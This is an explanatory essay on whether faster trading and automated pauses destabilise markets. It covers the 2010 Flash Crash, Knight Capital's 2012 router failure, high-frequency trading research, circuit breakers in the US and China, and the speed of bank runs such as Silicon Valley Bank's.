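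Slow computers also cut links between exchanges. US exchanges normally have to send an order to whichever exchange offers the best price, but they may bypass one that is responding too slowly. Staff slides from May 2010 (SEC and CFTC, 2010) list four exchanges that stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca: Nasdaq at 2:37, an affiliated exchange at 2:39, BATS at 2:49 and the National Stock Exchange at 2:51. The last two acted after the E-mini had begun to recover, so they cannot have caused its fall, but they may have made it harder to find buyers for individual shares.

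The other suspect is Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2015, US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel before they execute. Large sell orders make other traders think the price is about to drop, so the spoofer can profit from their reaction. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program ran for more than two hours before the crash and kept close to $200 million of false sell orders in the E-mini market. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him in 2020 to time served and a year of home confinement.

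The guilty plea is good evidence that Sarao manipulated the market, but it did not require anyone to prove that he caused the crash. According to the authorities' timeline, he turned his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Still, his orders may have helped scare off buyers before he turned the program off.

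These accounts are compatible, since false orders could have thinned the market before a large sale overwhelmed it as arbitrage failed. Machine speed alone does not explain the crash well, because the same high-frequency traders had behaved in much the same way on the three previous days without a crash. Their speed probably made the fall steeper once the large sale was under way, and it left people only minutes to understand what was happening.

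### The five-second halt

A safeguard called Stop Logic caused the halt. It triggers when a chain of stop-loss orders is about to move the price past a set limit because too few orders are on the other side. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new opening price by auction, as it did at the start of each trading day, and resumed normal trading.

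The halt therefore let buy orders collect before anyone could trade against them. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds. A pause could plausibly help in this way when the immediate problem is a lack of buy orders. It probably did little to slow the fund group's program directly, because five seconds is only a twelfth of the minute over which the program measured volume.

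The main reason to credit the halt is that the recovery began right after it. But this is one event, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halt. Stop Logic triggers only when prices are moving abnormally fast, and such moves often reverse on their own. The E-mini had also become cheap enough to tempt buyers who had been waiting. The recovery was strong enough for the market to absorb another 40,000 contracts from the program in about six minutes while the price rose. The timing does not show whether the pause, the auction or the low price brought the buyers back.

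The high-frequency traders' behaviour is only weak evidence of the halt's effect. Kirilenko and colleagues found that during the recovery these traders were less inclined than usual to buy while the price was rising. Several individual measures of their behaviour changed significantly, but a joint test of all the measures showed no clear change. Even a clear change would not prove that the halt caused it.

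Individual shares provide a rough comparison, which gives only weak support for pausing. The New York Stock Exchange switched a share from automatic to slower trading after a sharp move, but other exchanges kept trading the same share at full speed. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger because the overall fall was too small. Shares therefore had no common pause like the one in the E-mini, and many fell further after the E-mini had started to recover. However, shares also differed from the E-mini in other ways, such as having fewer buyers to begin with, so the missing pause may not explain the difference.

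Pauses by individual firms may have made the fall in share prices worse. Large trading firms told CFTC and SEC staff that many of their programs had stopped automatically after the sharp price moves so that people could assess the situation. Some firms then stayed out of the market or offered to buy only at much lower prices. Stop-loss orders kept arriving, and for some, the only bids left were placeholders as low as one cent. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but when many buyers stop and sellers carry on, prices can fall further. A halt that covers everyone avoids this problem because selling stops too.

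The five-second halt was too short to show much about human deliberation. A trader who was already watching the screen could perhaps cancel an order in that time, but hardly anyone could learn why the price had fallen, let alone discuss it. If the halt worked, it worked mainly by giving programs and waiting buyers a chance to send new orders.

### Knight Capital

The trading failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is a clearer case of speed making an error expensive. Knight, a broker, accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

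Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped when a counter showed that it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code used the same activation signal as the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests.

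The faulty server received 212 customer orders, which the router turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

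Knight's system lacked a corrective loop, because the part that registered when orders were complete did not pass this information to the router. The failure needed no amplifying loop, since neither price changes nor other traders' activity made the router send more orders. The number of unwanted trades depended mainly on how fast the router worked and how long it ran. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have sent 270 orders in 45 minutes.

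From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Faster reactions would not have helped, because staff did not recognise the e-mails as a warning.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alarms and did not display the limits Knight had set. It also fell behind when volume was high, so its figures were inaccurate.

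Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to start Power Peg as well. More time to think might have prevented this mistake, but Knight would have lost millions of dollars for each minute the router kept running. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If staff had disconnected the router first, they could have looked for the cause without adding to the loss.

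An automatic cut-off could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account with the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in about one second. A cut-off at that point would not have required anyone to diagnose the problem or react, although a limit set too low would also interrupt ordinary trading.

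The SEC also concluded that a second technician could have caught the missing code by checking the installation. That check would have slightly delayed the new software's launch without slowing the router once it began sending orders.

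## Does faster trading unsettle markets on ordinary days?

The Flash Crash and Knight's failure were each over within an hour. Economists have far more data on ordinary trading, and they use it mainly to measure what a trade costs and how much prices move within minutes or a day. Some have also studied sudden price jumps too small or too brief to make the news.

### What a trade costs

The spread is the gap between the highest price anyone is offering to pay for a share and the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell one. If those prices are $9.99 and $10.01, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents. A narrow spread is a sign of good liquidity, at least for small trades.

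The effect of trading programs on spreads is hard to measure because their owners choose which shares to trade. If they prefer shares with narrow spreads, those shares will have more automated trading even if the programs don't affect spreads. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, got round this problem by using a software change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until early 2003, clerks on the trading floor typed in most changes to the best prices. New "autoquote" software then published each change automatically, which gave trading programs faster feedback. The exchange introduced it for six heavily traded shares on 29 January, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on 27 May. Shares still waiting for autoquote served as a comparison group.

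A 2008 draft of the article covers 1,082 shares. Among the largest fifth of companies, autoquote narrowed the spread by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), compared with an average spread of 5.31. On a $46 share, that is just under a quarter of a cent. Dealers also offered fewer shares at the best price, but this drop was small relative to the improvement in the spread. Small companies' shares showed no significant change, perhaps because most of them got autoquote on the same day in May, which left few shares to compare them with.

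Spreads narrowed because dealers lost less to better-informed traders. Their losses probably fell because a program can withdraw an outdated offer sooner than a person can. This is a benefit of a faster corrective loop, but lower trading costs are little evidence of stability. Volatility also fell after the change, but Hendershott and colleagues do not attribute this to autoquote, because the whole market was rising for other reasons.

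### Do prices move more?

Hasbrouck and Saar (2013), in *Low-latency trading*, measured short-term volatility directly. They used Nasdaq records that time every visible order to the millisecond, for 351 companies in October 2007, when the market was calm, and 399 in June 2008, when the Nasdaq index fell 8 per cent. The fastest traders reacted within two or three milliseconds. To estimate how active these traders were, they looked for "runs", which are linked sequences of submitted, cancelled and replaced orders. For each ten-minute period, they calculated the average number of runs of ten or more messages under way.

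Prices stayed within a narrower range in periods with more runs. Calm prices might attract fast traders, so Hasbrouck and Saar predicted the number of runs in each share from runs in other shares outside its industry and index. Using these predictions, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in fast trading narrowed the price range by 0.44 standard deviations in 2007 and 0.65 in 2008.

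This only partly solves the problem, because fast traders may prefer hours when all shares are quiet. Prices move most in the morning, and the simple association between runs and volatility almost disappears once Hasbrouck and Saar control for the time of day. The estimates based on other shares shrink less, to 0.26 in 2007 and 0.37 in 2008.

The largest study, Boehmer, Fong and Wu's *Algorithmic trading and market quality* (2020), suggests the opposite. It used data from 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011, covering about 21,500 companies in an average year. Its measure of algorithmic trading is based on the number of order messages per dollar traded, since programs cancel and replace orders far more often than people do. To separate cause from effect, the study used the arrival of co-location, a service that lets trading firms place their computers next to the exchange's own. It compared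 the 12 months before and after co-location began in the 22 markets that introduced it during those years.

A one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading cut the effective spread, which reflects the prices traders actually get, by 0.7 standard deviations. It also widened the gap between a share's highest and lowest prices of the day by 1.2 standard deviations. Pension funds and other institutions still paid slightly less overall to carry out their orders, except perhaps in small companies' shares.

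More volatility is not necessarily bad, since prices should move when there is news. But Boehmer and colleagues found the same increase after allowing for company announcements and for how quickly prices absorb information. Programs might have made up for the larger swings if they had improved liquidity most on volatile days, but they tended, weakly, to improve it less on those days.

Co-location raised algorithmic trading by only about 0.11 standard deviations, so the estimate of 1.2 implies that its arrival raised the daily price range by only about 0.13. The method assumes that nothing else made prices more volatile in the same months. Exchanges began to offer co-location in the second half of the 2000s, which included the financial crisis, and the main analysis has no comparison group of markets without co-location. A second analysis that adds those markets also finds higher volatility,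 which makes the result more credible.

Boehmer and colleagues found higher volatility over ten-minute periods as well as over a day, so the length of the period measured does not explain why the two studies disagree. The disagreement might come from differences in their markets, their measures of fast trading or their ways of isolating its effect. In currency trading, Chaboud, Vega and colleagues (2012) found that programs' trades are more alike than people's, but they found no evidence that this causes excess volatility. Tsvetkova and colleagues claim in their review that fast programs regularly reduce short-term volatility, which seems too strong given these findings. The evidence that programs make trading cheaper is much more consistent, particularly for large companies' shares.

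### When the exchange is slow

Some of the delay in a market comes from the exchange's own computers. In *Latency and Asset Prices*, Kirilenko and Lamacie (2015) measured how long messages took to pass through an automated trading platform. The time varied at random and helped predict price volatility, even after they accounted for changes in the number of messages. In an article for The Conversation, Kirilenko explained that an exchange may respond to a command within a few milliseconds or take several seconds, and that prices are more volatile when the delay is longer and less certain.

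This delay is unpredictable in length and could plausibly unsettle a market. A dealer who has sent a cancellation does not know whether the old offer still stands, and may trade too much or too little. When the exchange catches up, many programs may act at once. Kirilenko (2019) adds in his slides, *High Frequency Trading, Winner Takes All and Stochastic Latency*, that random delay in observing a price makes the price's volatility more variable.

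But a delay can predict volatility without causing it. News can slow an exchange and move prices at the same time, and counting messages may not capture everything that slows a computer. The finding still suggests that a predictable delay is safer than an erratic one with the same average. Kirilenko therefore wants exchanges to publish their latency, and warns against hasty rules to slow trading.

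### Sudden jumps

Average volatility can fall while the worst days get worse. Suppose prices normally move by 1 per cent a day, but by 5 per cent on one day a year. If faster trading cuts the normal move to 0.9 per cent and raises the worst to 8 per cent, the standard deviation over a year of 250 trading days still falls slightly, from 1.05 to 1.03 per cent. Researchers therefore have to look for extreme moves separately.

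In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for moves in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such moves. The sizes of the briefest moves followed a different statistical pattern from those of longer ones, and the pattern changed at a duration somewhere between half a second and one second. Since even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice a check, they concluded that on shorter timescales machines interact only with each other, in a way that often produces extreme events.

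The count is large partly because it covers thousands of shares, and it works out at about 14 a day. A more serious objection is that a price can move very fast without any machines reacting to each other. Suppose a share trades at $10 and sellers offer only a few hundred shares at each cent above that. If one person places a single order to buy several thousand shares at any price, the exchange's software will fill it within milliseconds, pushing the price up through ten or more of these levels. That is a rise of at least 1 per cent, which meets the definition.

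Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon argue in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) that many such moves do start this way. They examined the most volatile months of roughly the same period and blamed the aggressive use of intermarket sweep orders, which US rules allow. These orders let a trader take all the offers at several price levels on one exchange without first checking for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, many of the 18,520 events reflect thin, fragmented markets more than unstable machines. Price data alone cannot settle this because they do not show who traded.

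*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), by Jonathan Brogaard, Allen Carrion and colleagues, uses Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that separate the trades of 26 high-frequency firms from everyone else's. The researchers selected the largest 0.1 per cent of each share's ten-second price moves. On average, the high-frequency firms traded against these moves, buying when others were selling heavily, and there was little sign that they caused the moves. But when several shares jumped at once, the firms traded with the moves and added to the pressure on prices.

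The threshold for an "extreme" move is low here. A trading day contains 2,340 ten-second periods, so the largest 0.1 per cent amounts to about two moves per share per day. The finding on simultaneous jumps is more relevant to crashes. A dealer can absorb heavy selling in one share because its losses there are small compared with its business in hundreds of others. When many shares fall together, the dealer reaches its overall risk limit and has to stop buying or start selling. According to Boehmer and colleagues, Anand and Venkataraman found a related pattern in Toronto, where high-frequency firms withdrew their offers at the same time in difficult conditions, which made liquidity more fragile.

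Charles Jones's 2013 review, *What do we know about high frequency trading*, compares the Flash Crash with the crash of October 1987 and a similar episode in 1962. In all three, intermediaries first steadied prices and were then overwhelmed, and Jones concludes that there is nothing unusually destabilising about high-frequency trading. The two earlier crashes show that slower intermediaries can fail in the same way, but three crashes are too few to show that speed makes no difference to how often crashes happen or how deep they are.

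Faster trading would be more worrying if it made shares more likely to fall together, because fast dealers stop helping when that happens. The little evidence available is mildly reassuring. Boehmer and Shankar (2013) studied India's National Stock Exchange, which introduced features in 2010 that encouraged fast trading. In *Low latency trading and comovement of order flow and prices*, they report that returns, liquidity and volatility then moved together less across shares. The paper is a preliminary draft about one exchange, and a weaker link between shares on normal days might not hold in a panic.

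### Why being first pays

Another criticism of fast trading does not depend on volatility. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that exchanges reward tiny speed advantages because they process orders continuously, one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and a dealer offers to sell 100 shares at $10.01. The price of a related futures contract then jumps, and everyone can see that the share is now worth $10.10, so the dealer's offer is stale. Ten equally fast firms, including the dealer, react at the same moment. The dealer sends a cancellation, and the other nine send orders to buy at $10.01. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the dealer's cancellation comes first only one time in ten. Otherwise, a rival buys the shares for $9 less than they are worth, which traders call sniping.

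The dealer recovers these losses by charging everyone a wider spread. A simplified version of the model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* shows by how much. Let h be half the spread, I the number of ordinary investors' trades per hour, J the number of public price jumps per hour, D the size of each jump, and N the number of fast firms. Per share offered, the dealer earns

I·h − J(D − h)(N − 1)/N

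each hour, and each sniper earns J(D − h)/N. Any firm can choose either role, so the two must be equally profitable, which gives I·h = J(D − h), or

h = JD / (I + J)

If investors make 90 trades an hour and the price jumps by 10 cents ten times an hour, h is 1 cent. Investors then pay 90 cents an hour through the spread, which the ten firms split equally, receiving 9 cents each. N does not appear in the formula, so more competitors would split the same 90 cents into smaller shares without narrowing the spread. Each firm also has a reason to spend money on being slightly faster than the rest.

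The prices of the E-mini and SPY, which track the same index, fit this account. Budish and colleagues found that a typical gap between them lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. In the meantime, one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

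They propose to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them all at the single price where supply meets demand. If the futures price jumps 40 milliseconds into the interval, the dealer has 60 milliseconds left to cancel the stale offer, ample time for a program. If the jump comes too late to cancel, the nine rivals bid against each other for the same 100 shares. A bid of $10.01 loses to one of $10.02, and so on, until the price is close to $10.10. The dealer then sells at about the new value and loses almost nothing. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than the others gains from its speed only if the news arrives in the last moments of the interval, which happens about one time in a thousand. Even then, it must outbid any other firm that is equally fast.

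This argument is mainly about rents, meaning income that firms earn from their position rather than from a useful service. In the example, the share price goes from $10.00 to $10.10 under either system without overshooting or crashing, but investors pay less under the batch auction.

Sniping may affect stability indirectly, because dealers who expect to lose money to snipers will offer fewer shares, so a large order will move the price further. A batch auction every tenth of a second would also let programs react to each other's trades only ten times a second instead of thousands. But as with the two booksellers, this would slow a spiral without changing whether each round makes it worse. A tenth of a second is too short for a person to intervene, and the delay would barely affect a loop whose rounds take minutes.

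### The cost of the races

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later measured how common and costly such races are, using nine weeks of successful and failed orders from the London Stock Exchange in 2015.

Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies, each had about one race a minute, and these races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average prize was only half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. Kirilenko's slides describe a similar concentration in US futures trading, where a few fast, aggressive firms dominated for two years and earned large profits at little risk.

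Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races work like a tax of about half a basis point on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, and that a market design that removed them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. They put the total for stock markets worldwide at around $5 billion a year, but that figure depends on other exchanges resembling London's. The cost to an individual investor is tiny, and it is compatible with the finding that automation has made trading cheaper overall, because spreads may have narrowed since clerks handled trades and still be wider than necessary.

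### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a small delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. If it delays every message equally, the order of arrival doesn't change and the same firm still trades first. To protect dealers, it has to delay one kind of message more than another, which fits the view that the outcome depends on relative speed.

IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, sends orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. Traders who cancel an offer face the same delay as those who want to snipe it. But IEX lets investors place orders with prices tied to the best prices on other exchanges, and it updates these orders itself, without the delay. When a price changes elsewhere, IEX adjusts these orders before a sniper can reach them. Edwin Hu, an economist, studied IEX's change of status for the SEC and found no sign that it had harmed the wider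 market.

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a more one-sided delay in 2015. Orders that would trade immediately had to wait a random time between one and three milliseconds, while certain orders that added new offers did not. If a large buyer began to trade on another exchange, dealers on Alpha could see this and change their prices before the buyer's next order got through. In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues concluded that the delay protected Alpha's dealers at the expense of the market as a whole. Lisa Anderson and colleagues (2018), in the Bank of Canada paper *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no evidence that trading costs changed across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time as it added the delay, so the effect of either is hard to isolate.

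Bad weather provides a cleaner test of how speed affects markets. The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which is quicker than cable but fails in heavy rain. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020), by Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov, examines these failures. When rain removed the fastest firms' advantage, dealers lost less to better-informed traders and trading costs fell. Traders don't control the weather, so the result is unlikely to reflect their own decisions. It supports Budish and colleagues' argument that differences in speed are costly, and is consistent with the benefits of autoquote, which gave every trader faster information.

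These tests are mostly about trading costs, and a delay of a few milliseconds on one exchange is unlikely to reveal much about crashes. Taiwan made a much larger change in the opposite direction on 23 March 2020, when its stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. US share prices reached the bottom of their pandemic crash on the same day, and volatility fell around the world in the following weeks, so a simple comparison of Taiwan before and after the change would wrongly credit continuous trading with the calm. Taiwan's auctions were also 50 times as far apart as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest, which gave someone watching the screen time to cancel an order that they would not have with the shorter interval.

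## Do imposed pauses calm a panic?

Unlike speed bumps and batch auctions, which delay orders every day, circuit breakers and bank closures apply only when a market or a bank is already in trouble. They last from minutes to days, which gives people time to act, unlike the five-second halt of 2010. But people who see a pause coming also have a reason to act before it begins.

### The case for a time-out

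On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by more than 20 per cent. The following January, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, recommended circuit breakers. Its report, quoted in BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, said these time-outs would give people a chance to think, hold back panic and advertise the shortage of buyers to "attract value traders".

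Value traders buy shares that they think have become too cheap. In a crash, they need time to learn that sellers far outnumber buyers, decide what the shares are worth and find the money. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that brokers can use a halt to reach their clients, get new instructions and collect margin, the deposit that covers a trader's possible losses. A halt is meant to stop the amplifying loop until the slower corrective loop, buying by value traders, can take effect.

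*Critical Market Crashes* points out that countries with strict circuit breakers in 1987, such as France, Switzerland and Israel, also had some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against circuit breakers, because a country with a volatile market has more reason to adopt strict rules.

The US circuit breaker, introduced in 1988, first triggered on 27 October 1997. The SEC (1998) reported that a 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5 per cent, stopped trading for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m. Prices fell quickly when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later, at 3:30 p.m., the index was down 550 points and the market closed early for the day. The index steadied the next day.

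### Fifteen minutes of trading in China

China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, after steep falls in share prices the year before. A 5 per cent drop in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent drop closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day, reaching the 7 per cent limit only seven minutes after the halt ended (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017).

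Three days later the breaker halted trading again. According to slides by Liu (2023), the market reopened at 9:57 and hit the 7 per cent limit three minutes later. Trading had started at 9:30, so excluding the halt, the market was open for about 15 minutes that day. The authorities suspended the breaker the same day.

China's two limits were too close together. After a 5 per cent fall, another two points would shut the market until the next morning, so anyone who needed to sell that day had to do it as soon as trading resumed. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the breaker failed to steady the market, delayed prices from adjusting to information and contributed to volatility. However, weak manufacturing figures on 4 January and a lower official rate for the yuan on 7 January also gave people reasons to sell.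 According to an abstract in Grafiati's *Academic literature on the topic 'Circuit breakers'*, one study found no sign that prices were drawn from one limit to the other, and recommended that China keep a breaker.

Chinese exchanges also limit how far each share can move in a day, and a few shares rose to their ceilings while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), the pull of these ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3 per cent of the breaker. Buyers of a rising share were presumably not panicking about falling prices, so they may have been hurrying to trade before the market shut. The sample is small, and other measures might give a different figure.

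### How a nearing halt can speed up a fall

Traders call this pull the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) published a model of it in the *Journal of Finance*. The 2017 draft works through the mechanism with numbers for a single trading day:

1. A share makes one payment, at the end of the day. News moves the expected payment up and down, with a volatility of 3 per cent a day.
2. Optimists own 90 per cent of all wealth. Pessimists own the rest, and at the start of the day they value the share about 2 per cent lower.
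3. Without a breaker, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. The price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth. If the optimists think the share is worth $100 and the pessimists $98, it trades at about $99.80.
4. With a breaker, a 5 per cent fall closes the market for the rest of the day. Investors who have borrowed cannot sell during that time, and bad news could wipe them out. So at the moment of closing, nobody is willing to hold shares on credit.
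5. The optimists must therefore sell the shares they bought with borrowed money, and only the pessimists can buy them. The price has to drop to the pessimists' valuation, however little of the wealth they own.
6. The optimists can see this coming, so they borrow less and hold fewer shares as the price nears the limit.

Near the limit, bad news lowers the price both by reducing the expected payment and by making a closure more likely. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the limit reaches 6 per cent a day, compared with a peak of about 3.2 per cent without a breaker.

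Larger swings make the price more likely to hit the limit. A price that moves at random and starts 1 per cent above the limit has a 26 per cent chance of reaching it within half an hour if volatility is 3.2 per cent a day, and a 42 per cent chance if volatility is 4.5 per cent a day. These figures assume a trading day of six and a half hours.

In the draft, the circuit breaker makes daily price ranges above 6 per cent less common but ranges of 4.5 to 6 per cent more common. It therefore looks stabilising to a regulator who counts the worst days but destabilising to a trader who watches prices from minute to minute. According to the 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

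The result depends heavily on what happens to borrowers. If the economy has enough safe bonds, rich optimists can hold all the shares without borrowing, and a breaker may then raise prices and reduce volatility. The closure in the model lasts until the end of the day, and its effect is weaker when less of the day remains. With a quarter of the day left, volatility peaks at 4.5 per cent. This suggests that a 15-minute halt would have a much weaker pull than a full closure.

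*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) gives another reason to sell early, one that does not depend on borrowing. Dealers lower their price as they take on more shares, so the first sellers get the best price. Some investors who do not need cash therefore sell early, in case many others need to sell later. A halt that stopped only these investors would help, but a regulator usually cannot tell them from investors who need cash now.

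The best breaker in this model therefore depends on when a shortage of cash is likely. If investors probably need cash now, the limit should be loose so that they can get it. If a later shortage is moderately likely, a tight limit prevents much needless early selling. But if a later shortage is unlikely, a tight limit leads more investors to sell early, because it caps how much they can lose by selling too soon. Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits what happened in China.

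### Four halts in March 2020

After 1997, the US exchanges moved their limits further apart. Under the current rules, which the SEC first approved as a pilot, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The index hit the 7 per cent limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

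*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a favourable study of these halts hosted by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, reports that returns steadied after trading resumed, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. It also reports that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao (2023) found that volatility and spreads rose at first when markets reopened, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest, roughly as the Brady task force had hoped. They conclude that the halts helped on balance.

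Chen and colleagues tested their own model on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a limit, prices became more volatile, further large falls became more likely and trading increased, according to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. These results match the model, but they are hard to interpret because a market near the limit has just fallen by several per cent, and markets usually become more volatile after a steep fall, with or without a breaker.

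Hui Chen also told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts in March 2020, because it showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices neared the limit. He would set limits wide relative to a market's normal volatility and look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Robert Kirby, a member of the Brady task force, wanted halts to trigger after smaller falls so that they would become routine. He told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that he would prefer a 15-minute halt after a 100-point fall to the 250-point limit then under discussion.

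The halts of March 2020 clearly did not end the falls, though nobody can know what would have happened without them. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent on the four days with halts. If the exchanges had used a second limit two percentage points below the first, as China did, the market would have shut for the day on 12, 16 and 18 March. That would have prevented the recovery on the 18th, when the index fell almost 10 per cent and then regained about half of that before the close. Because trading resumed, sellers who missed the first minutes after reopening could still sell in the afternoon.

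The gap between the first halt and a full closure may therefore matter more than whether traders know the rules in advance. They knew the rules in all three episodes. In 1997 and 2016, the limit that closed the market was only two or three percentage points below the first halt, and prices reached it within half an hour of reopening. In 2020 it was 13 points below, and prices never reached it. But this comparison rests on seven days in two countries, with very different news on each day.

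Researchers may not settle this question statistically soon, because a halt interrupts the price movements they would need to judge its effect. Winkelmann (2025) shows that when a halt begins immediately after economic news, standard estimates of the resulting price jump become unreliable.

### Sellers who go elsewhere

A halt is less effective if people can sell somewhere else. Moser (1990) warned that stopping one market shifts trading to those that stay open, as happened with individual shares in the Flash Crash.

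The modern US circuit breaker covers all the stock exchanges and the related futures and options, but not at all hours. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, argues that the 2020 halts worked well but that the coordinated rules should also apply before the official opening. Li and Yao found that the exchanges did not all reopen at the same time, so for a while all the selling went to those that had already reopened.

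Moser also raises a problem with credit. If a futures price cannot fall to its real level, traders who have lost money do not yet have to pay their full losses, and the traders who have gained are in effect lending them the difference. The pause does not reduce the losses, and it gives the losing traders more time to run out of money before they pay.

### Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run is an amplifying loop much like a market crash. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years but promises to return them on demand, so each withdrawal gives the remaining customers a reason to worry. Queues, travel and opening hours used to slow withdrawals, and many people blamed the loss of these delays for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

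Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew 25 per cent of its deposits on Thursday 9 March 2023. They were set to withdraw another 62 per cent the next day, but the authorities closed the bank first. Jonathan Rose's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023) compares this run with other large US bank runs.

| Bank and start of run | Deposits covered by insurance | Share withdrawn | Time |
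|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia, September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate, late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly a week or less |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% due next day | 1 day |
| Signature, March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% due next day | 1 day |
| First Republic, March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7–14 days |

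Continental Illinois lost about 4.3 per cent of its funding per business day. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was almost six times as fast, even before the withdrawals due on Friday.

Regulators blamed technology that allowed instant withdrawals, social media, and large uninsured deposits whose owners knew each other. Rose doubts that faster withdrawals explain much of the difference. Large companies could already wire money in the late 1970s, and by 1977 a transfer took only a few minutes. An official who dealt with the run on Continental Illinois recalled a calm lobby and staff crying in the wire room. Even a cheque took less than two days on average to clear. Phones and online banking probably let small depositors withdraw a few hours to a day or two sooner, but most of the withdrawals in all these runs came from big corporate accounts.

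A lack of insurance cannot be the whole explanation either, because Continental Illinois had little more deposit insurance than Signature did. Rose thinks the recent runs were unusual because the depositors were so closely connected or similar. Continental's corporate customers came from many industries. Silicon Valley Bank served start-ups that shared the same venture capital investors, who reportedly advised them to leave. Silvergate's customers were mostly crypto firms that paid each other through the bank's own network, so they could notice when others stopped. The whole run on Signature consisted of about 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each.

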